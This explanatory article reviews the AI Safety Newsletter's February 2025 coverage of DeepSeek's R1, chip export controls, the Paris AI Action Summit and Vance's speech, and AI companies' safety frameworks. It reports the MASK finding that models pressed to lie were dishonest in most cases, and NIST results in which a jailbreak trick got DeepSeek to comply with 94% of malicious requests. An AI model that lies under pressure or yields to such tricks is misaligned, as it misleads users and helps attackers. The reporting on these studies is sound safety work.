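# The AI Safety Newsletter in February 2025, the Paris AI Action Summit and Vance's speech

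## What did the newsletter print in February 2025, and was it right about DeepSeek?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit that Dan Hendrycks directs, publishes the AI Safety Newsletter, a free bulletin on developments in artificial intelligence and their risks. *AISN #45* (2024), its review of 2024, gives CAIS's mission as reducing "societal-scale risks from AI" through research, field-building and advocacy. The newsletter assumes no technical background. An issue usually has two or three short stories, often followed by a list of links. Hendrycks posted the issues of early 2025 on the forum LessWrong under his own name. CAIS still publishes the newsletter about every two weeks, and No. 86 came out on 24 November 2026.

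Two events dominated AI news in early 2025. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that sent technology shares down. On 10 and 11 February, governments met in Paris for the AI Action Summit, where US Vice President JD Vance gave a speech. CAIS published two issues of the newsletter that February, which contained a good deal about DeepSeek and almost nothing about Paris.

The Center for AI Safety sent out issue No. 47 of the newsletter in the week before the summit. The lead story was about DeepSeek, and the second covered a Google report on government hackers. The issue also linked to items on OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator, a Meta document on its approach to AI safety, President Trump's executive order on American AI dominance, the first measures of the EU's AI Act, and Elizabeth Kelly's departure as director of the US AI Safety Institute. Its only reference to Paris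 was a link to the International AI Safety Report, which the UK government had published ahead of the summit.

CAIS published *AI Safety Newsletter #48* on 18 February, a week after the summit ended, and did not mention it. The issue covered two of CAIS's own papers: "Utility Engineering", on whether language models have consistent preferences, and EnigmaEval, a set of puzzles for testing them. On 6 March, CAIS led *AI Safety Newsletter #49* with "Superintelligence Strategy", a paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI's chief executive Alexandr Wang. They expect states to deter one another from a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, and they want governments to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. The other story was MASK, an honesty test in which researchers ask a model a neutral factual question, press it to state a falsehood, and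 compare the two answers. None of the 30 models stayed honest in more than half the cases. CAIS noted in one line among the links that neither the US nor the UK signed the Paris statement. Neither issue mentions Vance's speech.

For the EnigmaEval benchmark, researchers at Scale AI, CAIS and MIT collected 1,184 puzzles from competitions such as the MIT Mystery Hunt, where much of the work is figuring out the goal of each puzzle. In February 2025 the best models solved 7% of the standard puzzles and none of the harder ones. On Scale Labs' current *EnigmaEval* leaderboard, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is first with 39.28% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is second with 37.12%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that scores like these cover both sets of puzzles together, so the gain on the standard puzzles is probably bigger than the change from 7% to 39% suggests. Some of the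 gain may come from models having memorized answers, since Scale tested most of them after the benchmark's release. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is not among the leaders, presumably because Scale has not tested it.

### The argument about DeepSeek

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is a network of numerical parameters, or weights, that a developer adjusts by training it on text. Researchers call the processing power this takes "compute". Running the finished model, or inference, also takes compute. DeepSeek published a model called V3 in December 2024 and built R1 on top of it. R1 is a reasoning model, which DeepSeek trained to work through intermediate steps before answering, using reinforcement learning, a method that rewards successful attempts. R1 is also open-weight, so anyone can download its parameters and run it.

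CAIS reported in No. 47 that R1 was about as good as OpenAI's o1 at mathematics, coding and scientific reasoning. R1 scored 9.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions, which was then the highest score of any publicly available system. Within days, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% and its Deep Research tool, which can search the web, scored 26.5%. OpenAI launched Deep Research without a safety report. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 53%, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026).

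R1 became a story outside the field because of its price. DeepSeek's app went to the top of Apple's download chart, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell 17%. One explanation for the fall was that a Chinese company had reached the frontier with a fraction of the compute that American companies had, so chips must matter less than people had thought. CAIS rejected this explanation.

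1. V3 was the hard part. Once DeepSeek had it, adding reasoning took little compute, and OpenAI had already shown with o1 that the method worked.
2. The famous figure of about $6 million covers only the computing power for training V3. Developing the model cost more.
3. Extra compute still buys something. More reinforcement learning should give a better model, a model can spend more compute on each answer, and companies will want to run many copies at once.
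4. Export controls, the US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips, chiefly to China, therefore still matter.
5. China will have very capable models all the same, and any strategy for AI safety has to accommodate that.

### What DeepSeek spent

CAIS was right about cost, and much of the evidence came from DeepSeek itself. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) counts 2.788 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chip and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour, for a total of $5.576 million. Of that, $5.328 million was for pre-training, the long first phase in which the model learned from 14.8 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words). This phase took less than two months on a cluster of 2,048 chips. DeepSeek notes that the total excludes earlier research and trial runs on designs and data. The total is also based on an assumed rent, not on what DeepSeek would have paid to own the chips.

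V3 was still efficient to train. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower performance, took 30.84 million GPU hours on a better chip, the H100. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), which makes the comparison, treats V3 as evidence that better algorithms would keep raising capabilities even if the supply of compute stopped growing. The mistake was to compare the price of one training run with the whole budget of an American laboratory.

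In February 2025, CAIS had no figure for the cost of turning V3 into R1 and relied on other commentators' arguments that it was cheap. *Nature* published DeepSeek's study of R1 that September. Training R1 cost $294,000, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, or about a twentieth of the cost of V3. It took 512 H800 chips, according to CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train*. Epoch AI had complained in *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* that the public discussion kept confusing the two training phases.

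The *Nature* study, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), also explains how the second phase could be so short. The researchers started from the base version of V3 and gave it problems whose answers a simple rule could check. The model made a group of attempts at each problem, and training favoured those that scored above the group's average. Nobody had to write worked solutions for it to imitate. On a 2024 American mathematics competition, the first version's score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during this training. Its output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so the researchers added further rounds, partly on curated examples, to get R1. They believe the potential was already in the pre-trained model, which is close to what CAIS had claimed.

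CAIS had also passed on a suspicion that DeepSeek may have trained its models on the outputs of OpenAI's, a practice called distillation. This is still unsettled. According to Scientific American, DeepSeek's researchers told *Nature*'s referees that R1 did not learn by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI models. That denial is narrower than the suspicion CAIS had raised, and the researchers granted that V3's training text came from the web and would have included AI-written material. One referee, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, could not be entirely sure that R1 had not copied OpenAI's examples, but he thought other laboratories' replications showed that the recipe probably works well enough without copying.

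The newsletter was imprecise on one point. CAIS said some users could run R1 on their own machines because its running costs were low. But R1, like V3, has 671 billion parameters, far too many for an ordinary laptop. At home, most people could run only the much smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs and released alongside it.

### Chips and export controls

The strongest evidence that compute still matters comes from DeepSeek's own chief executive, Liang Wenfeng. In 2024 he said that bans on advanced chips were the company's problem and money never had been. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* summarised remarks he made to investors, which leaked in July 2026. Liang said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's 950 chips to train a frontier model, but Huawei could give him only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years.

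An executive talking to investors has reasons to blame the hardware, but what the Chinese companies did fits what he said. When DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, it warned that a lack of high-end compute meant it could serve the larger version to very few customers, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). Three months later Moonshot, another Chinese developer, stopped taking new subscribers because demand for its model Kimi K3 was straining its supply of chips. Both companies were short of compute for running models, the use that CAIS had said would grow without any clear upper limit. American demand has not shrunk either. OpenAI raised its planned spending on compute through 2030 to $750 billion. Companies have used whatever DeepSeek taught them about efficiency to do more with their chips, and they have kept buying them.

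CAIS moved rather quickly from this to the case for export controls. It borrowed a line from a commentary by the think tank RAND, that the US should be glad DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,000 H800 chips and not on 200,000 of Nvidia's latest. That is a fair point about what more chips would have done, but it is weaker as evidence that the controls were working. Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until the US banned it in 2023, so R1 came out of a period when the controls were incomplete.

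Since then the argument has largely shifted to how Chinese companies get around the export controls. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, says Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which it had either smuggled into China or used remotely in Thailand. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations suspects that DeepSeek did something similar for V4, but only because the company published so little about the training. Shakeel Hashim, the editor of Transformer, sees all this as a reason to tighten the rules, and he favours two bills that were then before Congress. The Remote Access Security Act would stop Chinese companies from renting American cloud compute. Hashim argues that it makes little sense to ban the export of a chip that the same customer can rent. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips to verify their location.

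One serious objection to the controls is that algorithms improve too. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* uses V3 as its example and holds that even the most effective hardware controls cannot completely halt progress. CAIS concedes this in its own fifth step. The other serious objection is that controls push China to build a chip industry sooner than it otherwise would. Hashim grants that this is "certainly true" but answers that the value of the controls depends on timing, because a lead of a few years matters a great deal if AI is about to speed up its own development and much less if it isn't. No. 47 does not address this central question. The Chinese government is also holding chips back. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not yet sold its H200 chips to China because the Chinese government had not given permission.

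### How far behind is China?

The US government has tested DeepSeek's models twice, through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. In September 2025, CAISI compared R1, an update of R1 and the newer V3.1 with four American models. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software and cybersecurity tasks. One American model also did similar work for 35% less money on average, which weakens the claim that DeepSeek is cheaper. The results call for a little caution because the Trump administration's AI plan assigned the evaluation, and the announcement quoted Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates". NIST also reported in the announcement, however, that downloads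 of DeepSeek's models had risen nearly 1,000% since January.

The second evaluation is more useful because it estimates the size of the gap. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April 2026 and placed it about eight months behind the American frontier, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months. Part of the difference comes from the choice of tests. V4 looked roughly equal to the leading American models on the benchmarks that DeepSeek reported, and worse on several that DeepSeek did not report, including two whose problems are not public. On one of these, a test of rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

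CAISI converted these scores into a lag in months using a method borrowed from school testing. The method treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. It assumes that the chance of success is σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic curve, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Fitting this to thousands of results places every model on one scale, and CAISI then looks for the date when American models reached V4's level. V4 scored 800 points and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds are about twelve times V4's. On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The cost comparison had reversed since 2025, and V4 was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

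America's AI lead has probably shrunk since the start of 2025, but it hasn't disappeared. Kimi K3, which came out in July 2026, beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding on Arena, a site that ranks models, and Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), from the British and American testing institutes, found the model's cyber abilities significantly below those of the most recent frontier models. The UK's AI Security Institute estimates that the best open-weight models are four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

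CAIS's closing concession, that China would have very capable models whatever the US did, has held up better than the rest of the argument. The case for the controls is harder to judge, because nobody can observe what would have happened by 2026 if Nvidia had sold China everything it asked for. A gap of four to eight months could mean that the controls work, or that they leak and American companies stay ahead for other reasons, such as money and a head start.

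### Hackers and open weights

The second story in No. 47 summarised a report by Google's Threat Intelligence Group, which had found government-backed hackers from more than 20 countries using Gemini, Google's AI model, mostly as a research assistant. Iranian groups used it most, for tasks including researching defence organisations and writing deceptive messages. Chinese groups used it for reconnaissance and to study ways into networks. North Koreans used it to write cover letters as part of a scheme to place workers in Western companies and earn money for the country's nuclear programme. Google concluded that AI had made existing operations more productive without transforming them, and that publicly available tricks for getting round Gemini's safeguards had failed.

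CAIS drew a warning from this that goes beyond Google's findings. Google could see the misuse and close the accounts, but CAIS wrote that no one can track or prevent misuse of an open-weight model such as R1, because the user may be running a private copy.

Evidence soon supported the newsletter's point about safeguards. NIST reported that in the September 2025 tests, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8% for the American models. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that such tricks can get dangerous content out of R1 and that further training by users could undo its protections. Actual harm was slower to appear. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, written after the release of V3.2, concluded that anyone could easily strip the safeguards from an open-weight model, but that there were few concrete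 cases of serious damage.

In No. 80, published on 1 September 2026, the Center for AI Safety cited a Bloomberg report that Chinese state hackers using AI could now launch more than twice as many attacks as before. The Taiwanese researchers behind the finding said these groups mostly used DeepSeek. The hackers knew it was not the most capable model available, but it was cheap to run and seldom refused requests.

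This supports the February 2025 warning, with some qualifications. The groups were drawn to the model by its price and compliance, and the researchers do not seem to have named secrecy as a motive. The researchers also worked out which model the groups were using, so "untraceable" was too strong, even if nobody could then switch the model off. Closed models were also less of a barrier than the Gemini story had implied, because some of the same groups had successfully used ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude Code.

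## What happened at the Paris summit, and what did Vance argue?

The Paris summit was the third in a series that the British government started at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The first meeting was about "frontier" (the most advanced) models and the worst things they might do, such as helping people make biological weapons or escaping human control. It was small, with 100 people from 30 countries, according to *France's AI Action Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. *The Paris Summit* (Torchio, 2025) lists the Bletchley meeting's results as the first government AI safety institutes, a plan for an international scientific report on the risks, and a declaration that 28 countries signed, including the US and China.

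A smaller follow-up in Seoul in May 2024 mostly covered the same subject. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led the scientific report, presented an interim version. Ten countries and the EU promised to set up safety institutes and connect them in a network, and a group of AI companies made the safety commitments that fell due in Paris.

France then widened the agenda. President Emmanuel Macron's government called its event the AI Action Summit and invited India to co-chair it. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes: public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. More than 1,000 people from over 100 countries attended. There was a reasonable case for the wider agenda, because most countries do not build frontier models and have more immediate questions about jobs, electricity and whether they will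 have access to the technology at all.

France also wanted investment. Macron announced €109 billion for French AI over the next few years. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, announced €200 billion for Europe, of which companies and investors had pledged €150 billion.

The full International AI Safety Report came out in late January 2025. Bengio and about 100 other experts sorted the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and effects on society as a whole. Some harms, such as scams and fake sexual images, were already well documented. The experts disagreed about how likely other harms were and how soon they might come, especially loss of human control. They warned that governments face an "evidence dilemma" because waiting for firm proof of a risk may leave them unprepared when it arrives, while acting early may lead them to impose unnecessary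 measures.

The summit made very little use of this work. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher on AI risk who was in Paris, wrote in RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* that the organisers had "relegated" discussion of the report "to a back room". Sessions on security threats and on the companies' safety frameworks took place in hotels around the city. In RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet describe banners in the main hall that read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". The governments' final statement does not mention the report.

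### The statement and the refusals to sign

The Prime Minister of Canada published the full statement, in which the signatories listed six priorities: wider access to AI, AI that is trustworthy and safe, innovation without concentrated markets, good effects on work, environmental sustainability, and international cooperation. The practical measures were modest. Nine countries founded a platform to support AI projects in the public interest. The signatories also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, with the International Energy Agency, and a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs.

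On safety, the governments commended the Bletchley and Seoul summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks to "information integrity" (roughly, disinformation), but promised nothing new about dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

The number of signatories depends on the list. The Canadian version has 60 (58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission). Torchio also gave 60 on 14 February 2025, while CSIS has 61 and Climate Action has 63. Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has 73 entries because it includes organisations such as UNESCO and the company Hugging Face. It also lists Estonia twice and leaves out Cambodia. China appears on every full list, but the US and the UK did not sign.

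A British government spokesperson told reporters that the government agreed with much of the declaration, but that it "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. The BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* also reports that Downing Street denied following the Americans. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to see what the government disagreed with. The government's explanation fits two more favourable readings of the refusal. Campos and Touzet saw it as a possible sign that Britain would defend the Bletchley approach, while UKAI, a trade body, welcomed it partly because it kept open the chance of working closely with American partners.

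The American reasons are known mainly at second hand. CSIS reports that the US disliked the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. Ó hÉigeartaigh cites a Times report that the US had earlier insisted that the text not mention existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. If so, the US got only part of what it wanted. The final version has nothing on existential risk, but includes a passage on energy and the environment and several references to UN bodies and agreements.

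Britain thought the statement contained too little about security, while the US apparently thought it contained too much about other subjects.

### Vance's argument

Vance spoke for about a quarter of an hour on the morning of 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he began by setting aside "AI safety", the title of the first summit a couple of years earlier, and said, "I'm here to talk about AI opportunity."

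Vance's central argument was that AI could bring a new industrial revolution, on a par with the steam engine, but only if innovators take risks. He said heavy regulation deters them and "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He wanted governments to concentrate on letting companies build, and on supplying the power plants and chip factories that AI needs.

Vance gave four priorities for the Trump administration. It would keep American AI the world's "gold standard" and the first choice of foreign partners. It would avoid excessive regulation. It would keep AI free of ideological bias and stop anyone from turning American AI into a censorship tool. It would also favour workers, because he expected AI to make people more productive and never replace them.

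Europe was Vance's main example of what to avoid. He objected to the EU's Digital Services Act because it makes American companies take down content and police "so-called misinformation". He objected to the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, because small firms must either pay endless compliance costs or risk huge fines, and some simply block European users. He also warned governments considering tighter rules on American technology companies that America "cannot and will not accept that". The complaint about small firms is serious, but these laws cover online content and personal data, so their costs are weak evidence about whether a few companies should have to test their most powerful models for dangerous capabilities.

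Vance then said that the companies already ahead in the market were very often the ones demanding regulation most aggressively. When such a company asks for safety rules, he said, politicians should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. This is a sensible question because compliance is easier for a rich company than for a start-up, so a big firm can gain from a rule that costs it money.

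Vance's answer is doubtful as a description of early 2025, though. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had consistently opposed the relevant regulations, in public and in private, and that even Anthropic's support had been lukewarm. Vance didn't name any company or rule. Even if he was right about the motives, a rule that a company requests out of self-interest can still be a good one.

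Vance then warned about authoritarian governments. Without naming China, he said that some regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, propaganda and military intelligence. He promised to protect American AI and chips from theft and misuse and to "close pathways" by which adversaries could get dangerous capabilities. He compared cheap AI with the subsidised cameras and 5G equipment that such regimes export, and said that partnering with them meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". In *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*, Hallam (2025) interprets this as a reference to Beijing and mentions it alongside DeepSeek's release of a free reasoning model the month before.

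Vance told the summit, "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He left some room for safety in one sentence near the end of the speech, saying "this doesn't mean, of course, that all concerns about safety go out the window". He added that "focus matters", and that the focus should now be on opportunity. He did not say which concerns should stay or who should deal with them.

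The most revealing passage may be Vance's story about holding the Marquis de Lafayette's sword. He said such weapons are dangerous in the wrong hands but "incredible tools for liberty and prosperity in the right hands". The comparison describes misuse fairly and fits his promises to keep AI from adversaries. It does not cover loss of control, the worry that nobody would be able to control AI reliably, whatever their intentions. Vance gave no argument that this was unlikely.

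Vance left before von der Leyen and Macron spoke. On the main point, the European hosts were closer to him than his walkout suggested. Von der Leyen talked about Europe's place in the AI race, and both she and Macron promised to cut red tape. Macron differed mainly in thinking that people would not trust AI without rules. CSIS points out that the Trump administration agreed with Macron's decision to talk less about risk and more about opportunity. France had made that decision long before Vance arrived.

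### Who liked it and who didn't

In *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, praised the speech as a rejection of European precaution in favour of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try new things without asking first. It argued that the Biden administration had treated AI mostly as a source of danger. It also warned that if regulation weakens Western technology companies, China and other autocracies will fill the gap, and free speech and privacy will suffer along with the economy.

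Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and teacher, agreed with the change of subject for a different reason. He wrote in The Batch (2025), his company's newsletter, that "AI safety" is the wrong phrase. He thinks AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe in itself, because that depends on how someone uses it. He would rather talk about "responsible AI" and stop harmful uses, such as pornographic deepfakes. He accepted that some technologies can be unsafe in themselves, such as a badly built aeroplane, which is dangerous even with a skilled pilot.

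NIST's tests of DeepSeek help answer whether AI is more like the laptop or the aeroplane. The same kind of trick worked far more often on DeepSeek's most secure model than on the American ones. If safety depended only on the user, the trick should have worked about equally well on all of them. How a developer builds a model clearly matters, even for the misuse that Ng wants to prevent.

Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, also welcomed the end of "AI safety", but he disagreed with Ng's account of the problem. In *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, MacCarthy (2025) argued that fear of extinction had distracted governments from real and urgent dangers: disinformation, cyberattacks, and amateurs making chemical or biological weapons. He wanted developers to manage these dangers in the model itself and government institutes to keep testing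 for them. He also thought the US and the UK should have signed the statement, because doing so would have helped to marginalize concern about extinction. His position differs from Vance's because he wanted governments to redirect their concern about AI's dangers and continue testing.

The origin of the institutes he praised weakens his argument. They came out of the Bletchley process, which took the extreme risks seriously, so it is not obvious that one concern had crowded out the other. A test of whether a model can help with a cyberattack is useful to people in both camps.

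Max Tegmark said that the Paris summit had "guillotined" the process begun at Bletchley. The Future of Life Institute, which he heads and which had called in 2023 for a pause in training the largest models, urged countries not to sign the statement because it was vague and unambitious. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that innovation was impossible without safety. Mowshowitz accused Vance of choosing a path that would get everyone killed. That conclusion depends on his view of how dangerous advanced AI is, which many of his opponents don't share, but he was right that Vance didn't respond to that view in the speech.

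Ó hÉigeartaigh's case was easier for a sceptic to accept. The heads of the leading AI companies were predicting artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work, within a few years. He argued that governments did not have to believe them but would be reckless to ignore the possibility that they were right. He preferred a narrower effort on the security risks of the most advanced models to returning the next summit to Bletchley's agenda. He thought the narrower effort had a better chance, partly because it required less of the broad regulation that Vance disliked.

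Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". He wanted the next one to deal with keeping democracies ahead in AI, the technology's risks, and the economic changes he saw approaching fast. Vance would have agreed about keeping democracies ahead, but the two were further apart on the economy. Vance had said that AI would never replace workers, while Amodei warned that it had "the potential to be highly disruptive", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei urges faster EU response to AI challenges*. Amodei wanted governments to monitor AI's economic effects and make sure everyone shared in the gains.

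### What the US government did afterwards

The first changes after the summit were to the names of the UK and US AI safety institutes, which both dropped the word "safety" but continued testing. Within days of the summit, the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected its focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and fraud. In June 2025, the US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which has since tested DeepSeek's models.

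Some European officials had told CSIS that they were considering asking for an end to the summits, but India hosted the next one in February 2026.

At first, the Trump administration's policy was close to what Vance had said in his speech. He had promised an AI action plan without "an overly precautionary regulatory regime", and the administration published its plan that July. Even Anthropic publicly praised the plan, as Amodei later pointed out.

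In June 2026 the government moved far from the position Vance had taken in Paris. Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the top AI models up to 30 days before their release. The order does not require companies to get a licence. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

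Parts of this fit the speech. Access before release affects a handful of large companies, not the start-ups and graduate students Vance had promised to protect, and he had also promised to guard American AI from misuse. The action against Anthropic is much harder to reconcile with the speech. In Paris, Vance had presented controls on technology as a way to stop foreign adversaries, and 16 months later his government used them to take an American company's products off the market.

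Vance's own language has changed less. *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (ABC News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was calling for the industry to pace itself. Global News reported that Trump called the recent concerns about AI a "hoax", although he also insisted that he was not downplaying the risk. Vance described the companies' requests for regulation as a "Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026) in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. This repeated his argument about incumbents, which by then had better evidence because leading companies were asking for government action. He also criticised developers for demanding global governance while they kept building the systems they warned about. The Times of Oman's headline was that they should not build "Frankenstein" and then ask for regulation.

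Vance has also expressed unease about AI. Early that month he said he saw some "spiritual dark energy" around it (Lotz 2026, *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI*). At the end of September, in the week that companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump, he complained of "doomerism" and dismissed the idea that AI would become Skynet, the machine that starts a nuclear war in the *Terminator* films. But IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* reports that he also warned that powerful frontier models already pose significant cybersecurity risks. He had not given that warning in Paris, though cybersecurity was one of the risks that governments had met at Bletchley Park to discuss.

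## Had AI companies published the safety frameworks they promised for Paris?

Most of the companies had published something, but fewer than half had kept the whole promise. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework in time for the summit in France, explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Four more companies joined later. The British government last added names to its page, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), on 7 February 2025, three days before the summit opened, and DeepSeek was not on the list.

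*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), in AGORA's archive copy, sets out the commitments in eight numbered points. A company must name thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable without adequate safeguards, and outsiders should be able to tell whether a model has crossed one. It must explain how it will keep risks below the thresholds and what it will do if it fails. In the extreme case, it promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". It must also make named people responsible for meeting these commitments, report publicly on its progress, and explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part.

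The commitments are voluntary. A company may withhold commercially sensitive details, and its approach "may evolve" as long as the company publishes its reasons.

### Who met the deadline

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023, and OpenAI followed with a trial version that December. In the last days before the summit, Meta published its framework and Google published a revision of its own. A list dated 8 February 2025 from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, also names Amazon, G42, Microsoft and xAI, though xAI's document was only a draft. CAIS's newsletter linked to only two of these documents, Meta's in No. 47 and xAI's draft in No. 49.

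METR's March 2025 comparison covers twelve frameworks. Two came from Magic and Nvidia, which were not among the original sixteen signatories, so ten of the sixteen had published some kind of document within a month of the summit.

A company could publish a framework without fulfilling the whole commitment. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, graded all sixteen companies and found that ten had failed to fulfil some part of it, including Meta and xAI. Anthropic got the best grade, a B-, and six companies got an F. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the UN's telecommunications agency, ITU, summarises the same results as six companies complying fully, four complying partly and six falling short. The grades are one campaigning group's opinion, but the total of ten companies that complied fully or partly is consistent with METR's count of ten documents.

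The six at the bottom were probably the six that still had no proper framework at the end of 2025. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had published nothing. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

### How a framework works

For example, OpenAI defines its threshold for biological and chemical weapons fairly precisely. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the version OpenAI adopted in April 2025. A model counts as "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic technical background in the field, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The help has to go beyond what the novice could have got from tools available in 2021.

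To find out, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, using its most capable settings and the best supporting software available. Refusals would hide some of the model's abilities, and a determined user might get around them. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound because people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

If the model reaches High, OpenAI needs security controls during development and may not release it until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. An internal safety group reviews the safeguards and can recommend more. The chief executive, or someone he appoints, then decides, and may accept any remaining risk. Another level, "Critical", covers a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process itself through connected equipment. OpenAI must stop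 developing such a model until it has specified adequate safeguards.

Other companies use the same basic design, but they stop at different points.

| Company | What blocks a release | What halts development |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" capability without sufficient safeguards | "Critical" capability, until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Anthropic (version 2.2) | The model needs stricter safeguards, and Anthropic has neither these nor an equivalent stopgap | A model in training matches one that needs stricter security, and Anthropic does not yet have that security |
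| Meta | Significant help towards a catastrophic attack, unless Meta can reduce the risk | The model would uniquely enable such an attack, and Meta cannot reduce the risk |
| xAI | The model answers at least 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry questions, or is dishonest at least half the time on MASK | None |

xAI's entry is the easiest to check and shows that a number can still be a low bar. MASK is the honesty test that CAIS described in No. 49, and under xAI's rule a model could lie in 49% of cases and still pass. The empty cell matters more. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve frameworks. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI had none, although all four had promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not keep below the threshold.

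Under these frameworks, the companies make the decisions themselves. At Anthropic, under version 2.2 of its framework, the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" approved any stopgap. Anthropic went further than most in promising an outside review about once a year, but the reviewers would check only whether it had followed its own procedures, not whether the outcome was safe. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* still found that the leading companies' frameworks had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides.

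### The missing report on Deep Research

The newsletter reported that one company had apparently broken an older promise. OpenAI released Deep Research on 3 February 2025 without a system card, the report on capabilities and safety tests that normally comes with a new model. The Center for AI Safety wrote in No. 47 that this "appears to violate" OpenAI's commitment to "publish reports for all new significant model public releases". OpenAI and six other companies had made that commitment to the White House in July 2023. The commitment was non-binding and applied only to models more powerful than those already available, as the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* explained at the time.

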